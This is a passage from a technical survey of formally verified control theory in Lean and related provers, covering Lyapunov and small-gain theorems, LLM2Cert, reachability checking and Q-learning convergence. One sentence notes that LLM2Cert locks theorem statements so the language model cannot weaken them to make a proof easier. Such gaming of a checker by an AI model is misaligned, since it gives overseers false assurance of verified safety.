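The proof uses sublevel sets S_c, where S_c is the set of states with V ≤ c. A system that starts in S_c never leaves it, because V is at most c at the start and never increases. The proof must then show that sublevel sets can be used in place of neighbourhoods of K. Each S_c with c > 0 is a neighbourhood of K, because V is continuous and zero on K, so it stays below c on an open set around K.

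Conversely, every neighbourhood U of K contains some S_c. Suppose U contained none. Then for every n there would be a state outside U with V ≤ 1/(n+1). From some n onwards, these states would lie in the compact set S_δ₀, so a subsequence would converge. By continuity, V would be zero at the limit, so the limit would belong to K. The subsequence would then eventually enter U, which contradicts the choice of states outside U.

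Only the claim that a system never leaves S_c involves motion, and Doll and Shames point out that the proof never requires Φ to be continuous. The usual textbook proof requires continuity because it surrounds the resting point with a sphere and shows that V is too high on the sphere for the system to cross. A system that jumps could land beyond the sphere without crossing it. Doll and Shames add that their proof is easier to formalize because it doesn't need to estimate distances.

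A bouncing ball is a simple example of a hybrid system. Its energy per kilogram is V = gh + v²/2, where h is its height and v its velocity. V is constant in flight and falls at each bounce, when the velocity changes instantly. The other conditions also hold, so lying still on the floor is a stable state. A ball dropped from 5 cm never moves faster than about 1 m/s, because a higher speed would take more energy than it had at the start. This bound comes from the sublevel set of V. The theorem establishes only that some δ exists, so an engineer who needs a tolerance has to keep the sublevel set as well.

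Condition 4 does what continuous motion does in the textbook proof. Consider V(x) = x²/(1 + x⁴) and a system that goes from x to 1/x at every step, with 0 staying at 0. (Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so `x⁻¹` describes this system exactly.) The first three conditions hold, since V(1/x) = V(x). But a system that starts at 0.01 is at 100 one step later, so 0 isn't stable. Condition 4 rules this V out. V also becomes small far from 0, so its sublevel sets are unbounded.

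Stability doesn't imply convergence. The weight on the frictionless spring keeps its energy and oscillates forever. A stronger theorem in the library gives convergence if V has a negative rate of change everywhere outside K. Even a pendulum with friction fails that condition when V is its energy, because it loses energy only while it moves, so the rate is zero whenever it stops to turn back.

The library's page on *LaSalle's invariance principle* gives a weaker condition. From every state outside K in the region under study, the system must at some point reach a state where V is changing. A pendulum at its turning point starts to move again immediately, so it converges to rest. The region has to exclude the upright position, where the pendulum could balance forever. This theorem is less general than the stability theorem because it needs a system whose laws don't change over time, and the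 Lean version only covers continuous time, which excludes the thermostat. The Lean version states the rate of change with `HasDerivAt`, so the derivative must exist and Mathlib's default value of zero isn't enough.

### Bounding a loop by its gains

Lyapunov's theorem needs a description of the state and how it moves. For the small-gain theorem, an engineer can treat each component as a box that turns an input signal into an output signal. A component G has gain γ and bias β if, for every input u and every time t,

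‖G(u)‖ₜ ≤ γ‖u‖ₜ + β

where ‖u‖ₜ is the size of u up to time t. The library allows any of the standard Lᵖ measures of size with p ≥ 1. For p = ∞ the size is the signal's peak, and for p = 2 it is the square root of the signal's square integrated over time. The choice affects which components qualify. A sensor that always reads 0.1 too high has a bias of 0.1 when one measures peaks. With p = 2, the size of the same offset grows with the square root of time, so no fixed bias covers it.

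Let G₁ be a controller and G₂ a plant. The controller receives u₁, a command e₁ minus the plant's output. The plant receives u₂, the controller's output plus a disturbance e₂:

u₁ = e₁ − G₂(u₂)

u₂ = e₂ + G₁(u₁)

Leaving out the subscript t, the two gain bounds give

‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖e₁‖ + γ₂‖u₂‖ + β₂

‖u₂‖ ≤ ‖e₂‖ + γ₁‖u₁‖ + β₁

Substituting the second inequality into the first and collecting the ‖u₁‖ terms on the left gives

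(1 − γ₁γ₂)‖u₁‖ ≤ ‖e₁‖ + γ₂(‖e₂‖ + β₁) + β₂

If γ₁γ₂ < 1, subtracting γ₁γ₂‖u₁‖ from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ₁γ₂ bounds ‖u₁‖, and the same steps bound ‖u₂‖. The subtraction is valid only if ‖u₁‖ is finite, so the theorem measures signals up to a finite time t. The factor 1/(1 − γ₁γ₂) doesn't depend on t, so the bound holds however long the loop runs.

Suppose the controller has a gain of 0.5 and the plant a gain of 1.5, so that the product is 0.75. With zero biases and no disturbance, u₁ is at most 4 times the command. With a bias of 0.05 in the controller and 0.1 in the plant, the bound is 4‖e₁‖ + 0.7. The factor rises quickly as the plant's gain approaches 2:

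| Plant's gain | Product of gains | Bound on u₁, relative to the command |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 1.8 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 0.95 | 20 |
| 1.98 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | none |

If the plant's true gain is 2, the theorem doesn't apply, and the loop may or may not work. A plant that doubles its input gives u₁ = e₁ − u₁, so u₁ is half the command e₁, which is harmless. A plant that multiplies its input by −2 gives u₁ = e₁ + u₁, which has no solution unless the command is zero.

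A plant that multiplies its input by 1.5 has the same gain as one that multiplies it by −1.5, and the theorem depends only on gains. Schuster (2024) stresses in the lecture notes *Nonlinear Systems and Control* that phase, the relative timing of the signals, plays no part in it. The bound therefore has to cover the worst case. Here u₁ is only 0.57 times the command for the first plant, but exactly 4 times the command for the second.

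### Loops without a solution

Textbooks usually assume that a loop is *well-posed*, which means that each pair of external signals determines exactly one pair of internal signals. Jasim and Veres (2017), in *Towards Formal Proofs of Feedback Control Theory*, made this assumption when they proved the small-gain theorem in Isabelle/HOL, another proof assistant. Doll and Shames don't need it, because they describe the loop by a relation, the set of all pairs (e, u) that satisfy the loop equations. Their theorem states that every pair in the relation obeys the bound. The derivation above starts from signals that satisfy the equations, so it holds however many such signals exist. Doll and Shames credit earlier control theorists with this observation and report that it makes the Lean proof much simpler.

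The theorem can therefore hold for a loop that has no solution. Suppose the controller is off when its input is below 1 and otherwise outputs half its input, while the plant multiplies by 1.5. The gains are still 0.5 and 1.5. With the command held at 1.5, if the controller is off, its input is 1.5, so it should be on. If it is on, its input is 1.5/1.75, or about 0.86, so it should be off. No signal satisfies the equations, so the bound of 4 holds vacuously. A real controller would switch on and off rapidly because its components have delays that these equations leave out. An engineer still has to show that the equations have a solution and that they describe the hardware.

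### Gains as a contract

The small-gain theorem is useful when two teams don't want to share their equations. One team guarantees that the controller's gain is at most 0.5, the other that the plant's is at most 1.5, and together they only have to check that the product is below 1. The plant team can later replace the motor as long as the plant's gain stays below 2. Another theorem in the library covers components in series, whose gains multiply. Adding a sensor with a gain of 1.2 after the plant raises their combined gain to 1.8 and the bound on u₁ from 4 to 10 times the command.

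Schuster calls the theorem the foundation of robust control, in which one component is the model and the other is the model's error. The thermostat can illustrate this, because the same inequalities hold for signals sampled once a minute. The model assumes that each unit of heat warms the room by 0.5 degrees. Suppose the true figure is 0.5 + Δₖ, where Δₖ can change from minute to minute. The loop is then

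xₖ₊₁ = −0.5xₖ + wₖ, with wₖ = Δₖuₖ

If w never exceeds 1 degree, it can contribute at most 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 degrees to the room's error. The policy uₖ = −3xₖ turns 2 degrees into 6 units of heat, so the gain from w to u is 6. The gain from u back to w is the largest value of |Δₖ|. The product of the two gains is below 1 if that value is less than 1/6, which means the radiator's strength stays between 1/3 and 2/3, at least some fixed distance from both.

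For a constant strength, the earlier calculation allowed anything from 0 to 2/3. The small-gain condition gives the same upper limit but excludes strengths between 0 and 1/3, even though the room would settle with any of them. It also covers errors that the earlier calculation couldn't, such as heat that the walls store and release later, as long as the gain of the whole error is below 1/6.

This quantifies part of the modelling gap, but Lean can't establish that the real error stays below the stated value. Jasim and Veres note that engineers can measure bounds on gains in experiments. However, each experiment gives the ratio of output to input for only one signal, and a bound has to hold for all signals. Experiments can therefore show that a bound is too low, but confirming that it is high enough requires further assumptions.

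### What the library lacked in July 2026

The map Φ gives a state for every future time, but a differential equation doesn't always have a solution for all future time. The solution of ẋ = x² that starts at 1 is 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. As of July 2026, Mathlib had no theorem guaranteeing solutions for all time. For this reason, Doll and Shames write, nobody could yet prove the stability of a differential equation's resting point without using `sorry`. Their Lyapunov theorem is complete because it takes Φ as given, but an engineer who has only the equation would still need to prove that Φ exists.

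Mathlib also lacked Carathéodory's existence theorem, which covers differential equations whose inputs can jump. Doll and Shames consider it crucial for turning a state equation, the usual description of a plant, into an input-output system. The library's two halves share definitions, but an engineer with a state equation would still have to find another way to get the input-output map for the small-gain theorem. Doll and Shames plan to add both results to Mathlib.

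The worked examples are simple. They show that zero is a stable point of ẋ = −rx for r ≥ 0, that a global minimum of a Hamiltonian system (one that conserves energy) is stable, and that multiplying a signal by a bounded function has a finite gain. The equation ẋ = −rx has an explicit solution, so that example requires no general existence theorem. According to the documentation, the Lyapunov theorems cover only functions V that don't depend on time (*Lyapunov functions*).

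Lean checks the code in the documentation whenever the library changes, but it can't check the English descriptions. On the page *The exponential contraction flow in 1-d*, the formal theorem is about ẋ = −rx, but its description omits the minus sign and gives ẋ = rx, which makes the error grow for every positive r.

### Earlier proofs in other provers

*A Formal Proof in Coq of LaSalle's Invariance Principle* (Cohen and Rouhling, 2017) proved a slightly improved form of the principle in Coq, a proof assistant now named Rocq, and Doll and Shames later used the same argument in Lean. *A Formal Proof in Coq of a Control Function* (Rouhling, 2018) applied the principle to a pole on a moving cart. The controller, which Lozano and colleagues had designed and proved correct on paper, brings the cart back to its starting point and drives the system towards a set of states from which the pole approaches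 its upright position.

Rouhling found mistakes in the paper proof. The limit on starting states was missing a constant, k_E. If k_E is 0.25, for example, the limit without it admits energies up to twice as large as the proof can handle, and the control formula can divide by zero there. The proof was also circular. It relied on V never increasing to show that the system stays in the region where the formula is defined, but that had been shown only for as long as the system stays there. Rouhling corrected the mistakes, and the theorem still held.

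His own proof assumes that solutions exist and are unique. The only Coq proof of the necessary theorem that he knew of used a different library of real numbers. Doll and Shames cite this kind of split as a reason to build on Mathlib, where everyone uses the same definitions. Jasim and Veres had a related difficulty in Isabelle, whose library lacked a suitable norm for signals and two standard integral inequalities, so they supplied these themselves. According to the notes with the source code, users of their proof have to copy two supporting files into Isabelle's main directory by hand (Jasim and Veres, 2020, *Formal proof of the small-gain theorem by interactive theorem proving*).

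Formal proofs are also hard for engineers to read. *How Deduction Systems Can Help You to Verify Stability Properties* (Gleirscher, Massoud and colleagues, 2024) explains the main steps of an existing Lyapunov proof in KeYmaera X in the language of control theory. The example is a pendulum that a controller keeps upright. The paper lists the constraints on the pendulum and controller as an explicit hypothesis, so a reader can see which cases the proof covers. Because the prover's arithmetic handles sines and cosines poorly, the paper replaces sin θ with θ, which is 5% too large at 30 degrees and 57% too large at 90.

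The explicit equations also make it possible to check the physics, and there appears to be an error in it. The paper gives the pendulum's motion as

θ̈ = aθ + bθ̇ + c sin θ

where θ is the angle from the upright position, a and b depend on the controller, and c = −g/l for a pendulum of length l. Since g and l are positive, c is negative, which means that gravity pulls the pendulum back towards θ = 0. That is correct for a pendulum that hangs down. Gravity pushes an upright pendulum away from θ = 0, so c should be +g/l.

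For a pendulum 1 m long, a = −5 and b = −2 satisfy the paper's constraints, so the stability proof applies. But with the sign of c corrected, the simplified equation is θ̈ = 4.8θ − 2θ̇, and the pendulum falls over. The proof is correct for the equation as printed.

### Applying a general theorem to one machine

With a general theorem, an engineer doesn't have to prove from scratch that a Lyapunov function implies stability. For the thermostat, the engineer only has to choose V(x) = x² and check the four conditions, each in a line or two. Lean can also repeat the check whenever someone edits the model. If a colleague increases the radiator's strength to 0.7, above the limit of 2/3, V rises and the proof fails before anyone installs the radiator.

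Conditions 1, 2 and 4 concern only V, so Lean can check them without information about the machine. Condition 3 depends on Φ, which contains the physical assumptions. In the small-gain theorem, these assumptions are mainly about the plant's gain and bias. Jasim and Veres divide the verification of a control system into three stages: stating assumptions about the plant and the required performance, proving that the control design meets those requirements, and checking the code. General theorems help only with the second stage.

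Anyone applying these theorems must supply V for Lyapunov's theorem and the gains for the small-gain theorem. V is easy to guess for a thermostat with one state variable, but for a machine with many, finding a V that meets all four conditions is often the hardest part of the work.

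## Stability and safety certificates for particular systems

Lean can check a guessed Lyapunov function from any source. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) get their guesses from a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Their program gives the model a system's equations and a task, such as staying out of an unsafe region. The model returns a formula for a certificate (a Lyapunov function or a barrier certificate) and, if the system has inputs, a formula for the policy. SMT solvers and Lean then check these formulas.

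### From a guess to a proof

LLM2Cert first turns the guess into *proof obligations*, one for each hypothesis of a general theorem about certificates. Cao and colleagues proved these theorems in Lean under the assumption that the closed loop has exactly one trajectory from each starting state, for all future time, so their work doesn't supply the existence theorem that Mathlib lacked in July.

Next, the program tests the language model's guess by evaluating the obligations at about 5,000 sample points, and it sends up to five violations back to the model. A guess that passes this test still has to be proved.

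A router then sends each obligation either to SMT solvers or to Lean. If the solvers show that no counterexample exists, the obligation holds. If they find one, the language model receives it and makes a new guess. If they reach no conclusion within 30 seconds, the obligation goes to Lean, where the language model has up to six attempts and 15 minutes to write a proof.

A language model could make the proof easier by weakening the statement, so the program locks the statement and its definitions and accepts only the body of a proof. It also rejects `sorry` and any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. If Lean also fails, the language model receives the diagnostics and can propose a different certificate, with a limit of five certificates and 40 minutes per system.

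The model repaired more failed proofs when it received more detailed feedback. Cao and colleagues had it retry 26 obligations whose first Lean proof had failed. It repaired 1 when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given the raw compiler output, and 21 when given sorted errors, the remaining goal and matching lemmas from Mathlib.

### Why "δ-sat" settles nothing

One of the solvers, dReal, can handle sines, cosines and exponentials, which Z3 and Yices can't. However, it may return "δ-sat", which is less informative than a counterexample because it means only that a slightly weakened version of the question has a solution. Cao and colleagues set δ to 0.001.

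Suppose the obligation is that some quantity g(x) is positive throughout a region. The solver looks for an x with g(x) ≤ 0, but the weakened condition is g(x) ≤ 0.001. If the smallest value of g is 0.0005, the obligation holds but the solver returns δ-sat. It can also return δ-sat when the smallest value is −5 and the obligation fails. LLM2Cert therefore treats δ-sat as inconclusive and passes the obligation to Lean.

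With Lyapunov functions, δ-sat is often unavoidable. For the system ẋ = −x with V = x², the rate of change of V is −2x², which is negative everywhere except at zero, so the system converges to zero. No non-zero x satisfies −2x² ≥ 0, so there is no counterexample. But with δ = 0.001, the weakened condition is −2x² ≥ −0.001, which holds for every x within 0.022 of zero. A smaller δ shrinks this interval but doesn't remove it.

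For this reason, many earlier tools leave out a small ball around the resting point. One system in the benchmark had a published proof only for states at a distance between 0.01 and 10 from the origin. Such a proof doesn't rule out the system circling inside the ball forever. An error of a hundredth of a degree would hardly matter in a thermostat, but the result is still weaker than convergence. The Lean proof that −2x² is negative for non-zero x doesn't need a ball or δ.

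### One system worked through

Cao and colleagues follow one system through the whole process:

ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀

ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

Without the inputs, these equations could describe a weight on a spring, with position x₁, velocity x₂ and friction that varies with position. The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). Each input must stay between −1 and 1.

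The language model proposed the barrier

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

and the policy u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). W is positive inside the unit circle, zero on it and negative outside. (The signs are the reverse of those in the thermostat's barrier certificate.) The model's first reply contained the same barrier but began with "B =", which the program couldn't parse, so it had to send the formula again.

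The proposal leads to four obligations:

| Obligation | Why it holds | Checked by |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs stay within their limits | x/(1 + x²) is never larger than 1/2 in size | cvc5 |
| W ≥ 0 at every starting state | W is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 | Z3 |
| W < 0 at every unsafe state | The nearest one is 1.83 from the origin, so W is at most −2.34 | Z3 |
| W is increasing wherever W = 0 | Its rate of change is at least 0.3 | Lean |

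The last obligation ensures that the state stays inside the disc. To leave, the state would have to cross the circle outwards, with W falling from positive to negative, but W is rising at every point of the circle.

This obligation contains a cosine, which rules out Z3 and Yices. dReal needs finite bounds on the variables, but the stated domain is the whole plane. cvc5 accepted the problem but ran out of time. Still, the problem may not have needed Lean. Every point on the unit circle has coordinates between −1 and 1, so adding those bounds would not have changed the problem, and dReal might then have solved it.

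For the Lean proof, differentiate W and substitute the equations and the policy:

Ẇ = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (x₁²/5 − 7/5)x₁x₂ + (2/5)(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1. The denominators in the first two terms are then at most 2, so those terms are at least x₁² and x₂², and their sum is at least 1. In the third term, the bracket lies between −1.4 and −1.2 and the product x₁x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the term is at least −0.7. The last term is never negative, because a cosine is at least −1. Therefore Ẇ is at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

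The language model needed three attempts to write this in Lean. In the first, it cited a lemma about cosines without its full name, and in the second, it used a replacement lemma with the wrong syntax. In the accepted proof, the tactic `ring` confirms the formula for Ẇ and `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, combines the bounds.

### What the margin of 0.3 buys

The obligation requires only that Ẇ be positive. The 0.3 margin appears inside the proof, so an engineer who wants to rely on it has to state it as a separate theorem, which the same proof would establish. Doing so is worthwhile because the margin determines how wrong the equations can be. Cao and colleagues don't calculate that allowable error, so the following figures are not theirs.

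Suppose the real system moves at the modelled rate plus an unknown error (e₁, e₂) of length |e|. Then Ẇ changes by −2(x₁e₁ + x₂e₂), which is at most 2|e| in size on the unit circle. If |e| is below 0.15, the change is smaller than 0.3, so Ẇ remains positive and the system stays in the disc forever. The error may vary with time and state. It can be larger inside the disc, as long as the state still moves continuously, because the argument uses only what happens on the circle.

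The same 0.15 can pay for imperfect sensors and computers:

- The function x/(1 + x²) never changes faster than x. If the policy sees a state that is wrong by less than 0.15, its inputs are therefore also wrong by less than 0.15.
- Inside the disc, the state moves at a speed below 2. A computer that updates the inputs every 0.07 time units works with a state that is out of date by less than 0.14.

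These errors add up, so a sensor error of 0.1 would leave only 0.05 for everything else.

The bound of 0.15 assumes that the error pushes the state straight outwards, which is often too pessimistic. If both actuators deliver less than the policy asks for, the general bound allows a loss of 22%, because the two inputs together have a length of at most 2/3 on the circle. A direct calculation allows any loss below 30%, since weak actuators shrink only the first two terms of Ẇ, which start at 1 or more. The lower bound of 0.3 is also cautious, because evaluating the formula around the circle gives a minimum of about 0.83. That would raise the tolerated error to about 0.41, but nobody has proved that figure in Lean.

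A modest error in the equations is harmless here, whereas the braking theorem had no margin for error. The engineer still has to check whether the real error is below 0.15.

The equations come from an earlier benchmark, which gives each state its own input. This doesn't fit a weight on a spring. If x₁ is its position and x₂ its velocity, then ẋ₁ = x₂ by definition, and no motor can add u₀ to it. Removing u₀ changes ẋ₁ by 1/2 at the point (1, 0), and Ẇ there falls from 1 under the proposed policy to 0. This certificate therefore fails for a machine with an ordinary motor, although another certificate might work.

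### Results on 105 systems

Cao and colleagues tested LLM2Cert on DynaCertBench, a benchmark they assembled. They collected 233 problems from earlier work and kept 80 after removing duplicates, close variants and problems outside their scope. They then extended 11 of the collected systems, for instance by limiting the inputs, and wrote 14 new ones with five to ten state variables. Of the 80 problems, 32 come from BarrierBench, a set of 100 safety problems that Taheri and colleagues published in 2025. The method they tested on it also had a language model propose barriers and receive counterexamples from solvers, but it replaced functions such as the cosine with polynomial approximations.

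LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 systems. It succeeded on 66 of the 80 from earlier work, 7 of the 11 extended ones and 8 of the 14 new ones. The rate may be lower on the new systems because they are larger, or because the language model had seen some of the published problems, with their solutions, in its training data. The results can't separate these explanations.

The first guess needed no feedback for 63 of the 81 systems. Combining solvers with Lean mattered more than feedback. The program verified 57 systems with solvers alone and 60 with Lean alone.

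The comparison with five earlier tools covers the 51 systems that at least one of them could accept. Together, those tools verified 19 systems under their own conditions, but only 11 of the 19 certificates passed a check under the strict conditions, which allow no excluded ball and no numerical tolerance. Of the other eight, the check returned δ-sat for four, and four failed a stricter recheck of a floating-point calculation. These results are inconclusive, so the eight certificates may still be correct. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51 systems but missed two that an earlier tool had solved.

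To compare the solvers with Lean directly, Cao and colleagues kept the 81 successful certificates fixed and gave each method 15 minutes per obligation:

| | Solvers only | Lean only |
|---|---|---|
| 41 polynomial systems verified | 41 | 30 |
| 40 other systems verified | 18 | 34 |
| Average time, polynomial systems | 1.7 s | 512 s |
| Average time, other systems | 8.3 s | 638 s |

Lean added nothing to the solvers' results on polynomial systems and took about 300 times as long. Its advantage was in equations with terms such as sines and exponentials. Raising the solvers' time limit from 30 seconds to 15 minutes per obligation only increased the number of systems they verified from 58 to 59.

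### How much Lean's kernel checked

Cao and colleagues describe the outcome as machine-checkable guarantees, but Lean proved only 43 of the 296 obligations that the 81 certificates produced. Solvers settled the other 253, or 85%. A solver reports only that no counterexample exists, and Lean's kernel never checks the reasoning behind that report. Lean proved no obligations for 52 of the 81 systems (all the polynomial systems and 11 others), so everything specific to those systems depends on the solvers' code.

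In the comparison run, the program used Lean alone and completed proofs for 64 of the 81 certificates, so a reader who doesn't want to trust the solvers can use those. Each of the remaining 17 has at least one obligation that still depends on a solver.

A reader also has to trust the program that connects the parts. It translates each guess into questions for the solvers and statements for Lean, and it decides when a system counts as verified. If it dropped a minus sign, the solvers and Lean could give correct answers about the wrong system. Cao and colleagues used Lean 4.32.2, the release that fixed July's soundness bug in the kernel.

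### The 24 systems without a certificate

A failure to find a certificate doesn't mean a system is unsafe. In ten of the 24 failures, the last recorded event was a timeout during a Lean call or the end of the 40 minutes. Six runs never produced a formula that the program could parse. Three ended with unusable Lean output, three with other Lean timeouts and one with a limit on requests to the language model. Only one ended with a message from the language model that it couldn't complete the proof. Three of the 24 runs also contained a confirmed counterexample to some obligation, which rules out that particular guess but not every other one.

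At least one benchmark system is safe but has no certificate of the required kind. Its equations are ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = x₁. Both variables start at or below zero, and the unsafe states are those with x₁ > 0. Neither variable can rise while both are at or below zero, so the system never becomes unsafe.

The difficulty is at the origin, which is a permitted starting state with unsafe states right beside it. A barrier W must be zero or positive at the origin and negative at the unsafe states. Since W is continuous, it must be zero at the origin. The last obligation then requires W to be increasing there, but the system is at rest at the origin, so W can't change. No formula can meet that condition, so if LLM2Cert's checks are sound, this system is among the 24. The earlier work it comes from had proved the system safe by using several functions together.

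The strict inequality that excludes this system also creates a margin for error in the equations. When Ẇ = 0 on the boundary, the state could cross it if the equations are off by an arbitrarily small amount.

### Checking computed reachable sets

A certificate covers every trajectory without computing any of them. Reachability tools instead work in short time steps to compute a set that should contain every state the system can reach from its starting states, then check whether that set overlaps the unsafe region. This doesn't require guessing a certificate, but the result covers only the time span computed and depends on a long floating-point calculation in a large program.

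In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, Qian and Platzer (2026) leave the calculation to existing tools and check the output. They use *Taylor models*, which pair a polynomial that approximates the trajectories with an interval that should contain the error. The check rewrites the differential equation as an integral equation, in which the state at time t is the starting state plus the accumulated rate of change. If substituting any continuous function within the claimed error interval into the right-hand side always gives a result within that interval, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true trajectory lies within it too.

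The example is ẋ = x², with a starting value z between 1 and 1.25 and a time span of 1/8. The polynomial is z + z²t, with a claimed error of at most 0.125 in either direction. Substituting the polynomial and its error interval into the integral gives errors between −0.047 and 0.082, which fit inside the claimed interval, so the claim is correct. The exact solution, z/(1 − zt), agrees with this bound. For z = 1.25, it reaches 1.481 at t = 1/8, compared with 1.445 from the polynomial.

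For longer time spans, the checker repeats this test at every step and confirms that the set at the end of each step fits inside the set at the start of the next.

Qian and Platzer built one checker in KeYmaera X and another in Lean. They state the Lean version's results in differential dynamic logic, the logic behind KeYmaera X. A single Lean theorem shows that any formula the checking program accepts is true. Lean then runs the compiled program on each tool's output, so readers also have to trust the compiler. They don't have to trust whoever wrote the program, which is useful because Qian and Platzer had help from a language model, GPT Astra.

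Running compiled code makes the Lean checker fast enough for real traces. It checked 10,001 steps of a chemical reaction model in 103 seconds. The KeYmaera X version took 459 seconds to check the first ten of those steps. At that rate, the whole trace would take more than five days. On most other problems, the KeYmaera X version couldn't finish one step in a reasonable time. KeYmaera X also passes its real arithmetic to Z3 or Mathematica, so its small kernel doesn't check everything either.

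Of 17 traces from three reachability tools, the Lean checker certified all eight from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. Eight of the nine failed at the first step. A rejected trace can still enclose the true trajectories, but Qian and Platzer investigated the failures and found enclosures that were wrong. For ẋ = x² with starting values between 7/8 and 9/8, Flow* gave an upper bound that the trajectory from 9/8 exceeds by about 5 × 10⁻⁸. On a similar problem, JuliaReach's upper bound was too low by about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

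No sensor on a car could detect errors of that size. They still matter because both tools are supposed to give guaranteed bounds, and a bug that causes a tiny error in one problem might cause a larger one in another.

### Tight enclosures and wrong models

A reachable set can be almost exact for the equations and still say little about a machine that departs from them. In the example with ẋ = x², the computed errors stop 0.043 short of the upper limit. Over a time span of 1/8, the test would therefore tolerate an error of up to 0.34 in the equation. (This figure and the next are again not from the paper.)

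Practical tools are designed to produce much narrower intervals. One benchmark is the Van der Pol oscillator, an electrical circuit that sustains its own oscillation. In the first step of Ariadne's trace, the interval for x extends about 5 × 10⁻⁹ either way, and the step lasts about 0.02 time units. A steady error of more than 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ in ẋ, in at least one direction, would carry the state out of the interval before the step ends, whereas the disc in the earlier example could tolerate an error of 0.15.

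The oscillator might still stay well within its safety limit, but this trace wouldn't prove it. An engineer would have to put the uncertainty into the equations before computing the set. An unknown constant is easy to include as a state variable with a zero rate of change and a range of starting values. Qian and Platzer's format covers only fixed polynomial equations, so it has no similar way to represent an error that varies unpredictably.

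The theorem about the oscillator establishes that its second variable stays below 2.75 for 7 time units. It also doesn't cover what happens after that.

*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) shows how a finite calculation can guarantee safety for all time. It considers controllers that choose an input at regular intervals and hold it until the next choice. A *control envelope* lists the permitted inputs for each state. Suppose that, as with the braking rule, any permitted input keeps the system safe for one interval and leaves it in a state that again has a permitted input. Then, by induction, every controller that keeps to the envelope is safe forever.

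Each interval is short enough for a reachability tool to handle. Hellwig and colleagues use tools that work with *zonotopes*, symmetric shapes with flat sides that a computer can add and transform quickly even in many dimensions. The proof must then show that one zonotope lies inside another, but KeYmaera X's general method for real arithmetic is too slow for that. So a floating-point program searches for a witness, a small set of numbers that makes the containment easy to confirm, and KeYmaera X checks it. If rounding errors have made the witness invalid, the check fails and the engineer has to search again.

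## Convergence of Q-learning and temporal-difference learning in Lean

Every certificate in the previous section depends on equations written in advance, whereas Q-learning learns without them, from the states, actions and rewards of one long run. In November 2025 Zhang posted a Lean proof that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values, along with a similar proof for linear temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates how well a given policy performs. The paper has since appeared in the Reinforcement Learning Journal. Earlier work in Coq and Isabelle had covered the easier case in which the transition probabilities are known.

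### When the transition probabilities are known

Let q*(s,a) be the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. These values satisfy the Bellman equation:

q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) max_b q*(s′,b)

where the sum runs over the next states s′. *Value iteration* starts with any table of numbers q(s,a) and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side. If every entry is within ε of the correct value, every entry of the next table is within γε, because neither averaging nor taking a maximum can enlarge the largest error. A map that shrinks distances by a fixed factor like this is a *contraction*. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the largest error to less than a hundredth of its initial size.

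In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) formalized this argument in Coq, along with results on policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They did this because methods for making reinforcement learning safe still rely on the learning algorithm's code being correct. Their example is a game in which a turtle on a 5 × 5 grid moves in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. They proved that the game is a Markov decision process, so all their theorems apply to it.

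Two projects did similar work in Isabelle: Chevallier and Fleuriot (2021), in *Formalising the Foundations of Discrete Reinforcement Learning in Isabelle/HOL*, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2022), in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*. The second project continued with *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (2024). Both drew on Martin Puterman's textbook, but only Chevallier's project reported a gap in the book's proof that an optimal policy exists. Chevallier (2024), in *Verification using Formalised Mathematics and Theorem Proving of Reinforcement and Deep Learning*, describes the gap and closes it for finite problems. He had followed the book's matrix calculations, whereas Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had used more abstract probability theory. He concludes that anyone who wants to find weaknesses in a published proof should stay close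 to it.

The CertRL paper claims that policy iteration reaches an optimal policy in finite time. He also looked for this result in the Coq files but couldn't find it, and he proved it in Isabelle.

Zhang classifies all this work as dynamic programming because the algorithms use no random samples. An algorithm that learns from experience doesn't have access to p, so it can't compute the right-hand side of the Bellman equation.

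### The two algorithms

Q-learning replaces the average over next states with the one next state that actually occurred. Suppose the machine takes action A in state S, receives the reward R and arrives in S′. The algorithm then changes one entry of its table:

q(S,A) ← q(S,A) + αₜ[R + γ max_b q(S′,b) − q(S,A)]

The step size αₜ determines how far the entry moves. If the entry is 5, the reward is 1, the best entry for the next state is 6 and γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 5.4 = 6.4. With a step size of 0.1, the entry moves to 5.14.

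Linear TD learning evaluates a fixed policy and doesn't need a table. It describes each state by a short list of numbers x(s), its *features*, and estimates the state's value as the weighted sum x(s)·w. After each transition, it adjusts the weights:

w ← w + αₜ[R + γx(S′)·w − x(S)·w]x(S)

A thermostat with a thousand temperature bands could use two features, the error and its square, and learn two weights instead of a thousand values.

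With its names shortened, the conclusion of the Q-learning theorem in Lean is:

```lean
∀ᵐ ω ∂samples, Tendsto (fun n => q n ω) atTop (𝓝 optimal_q)
```

Here ω is an infinite run, and `∀ᵐ` means "for all runs except a set of probability zero". For each run outside that set, the table after n updates tends to the table of optimal values as n grows. Convergence can fail on the excluded runs. For example, a policy that tosses a coin to choose between two actions could get heads forever and never try the second, but the probability of that is zero. The linear TD theorem has the same form, with the weights tending to a vector w*.

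### What the theorems assume

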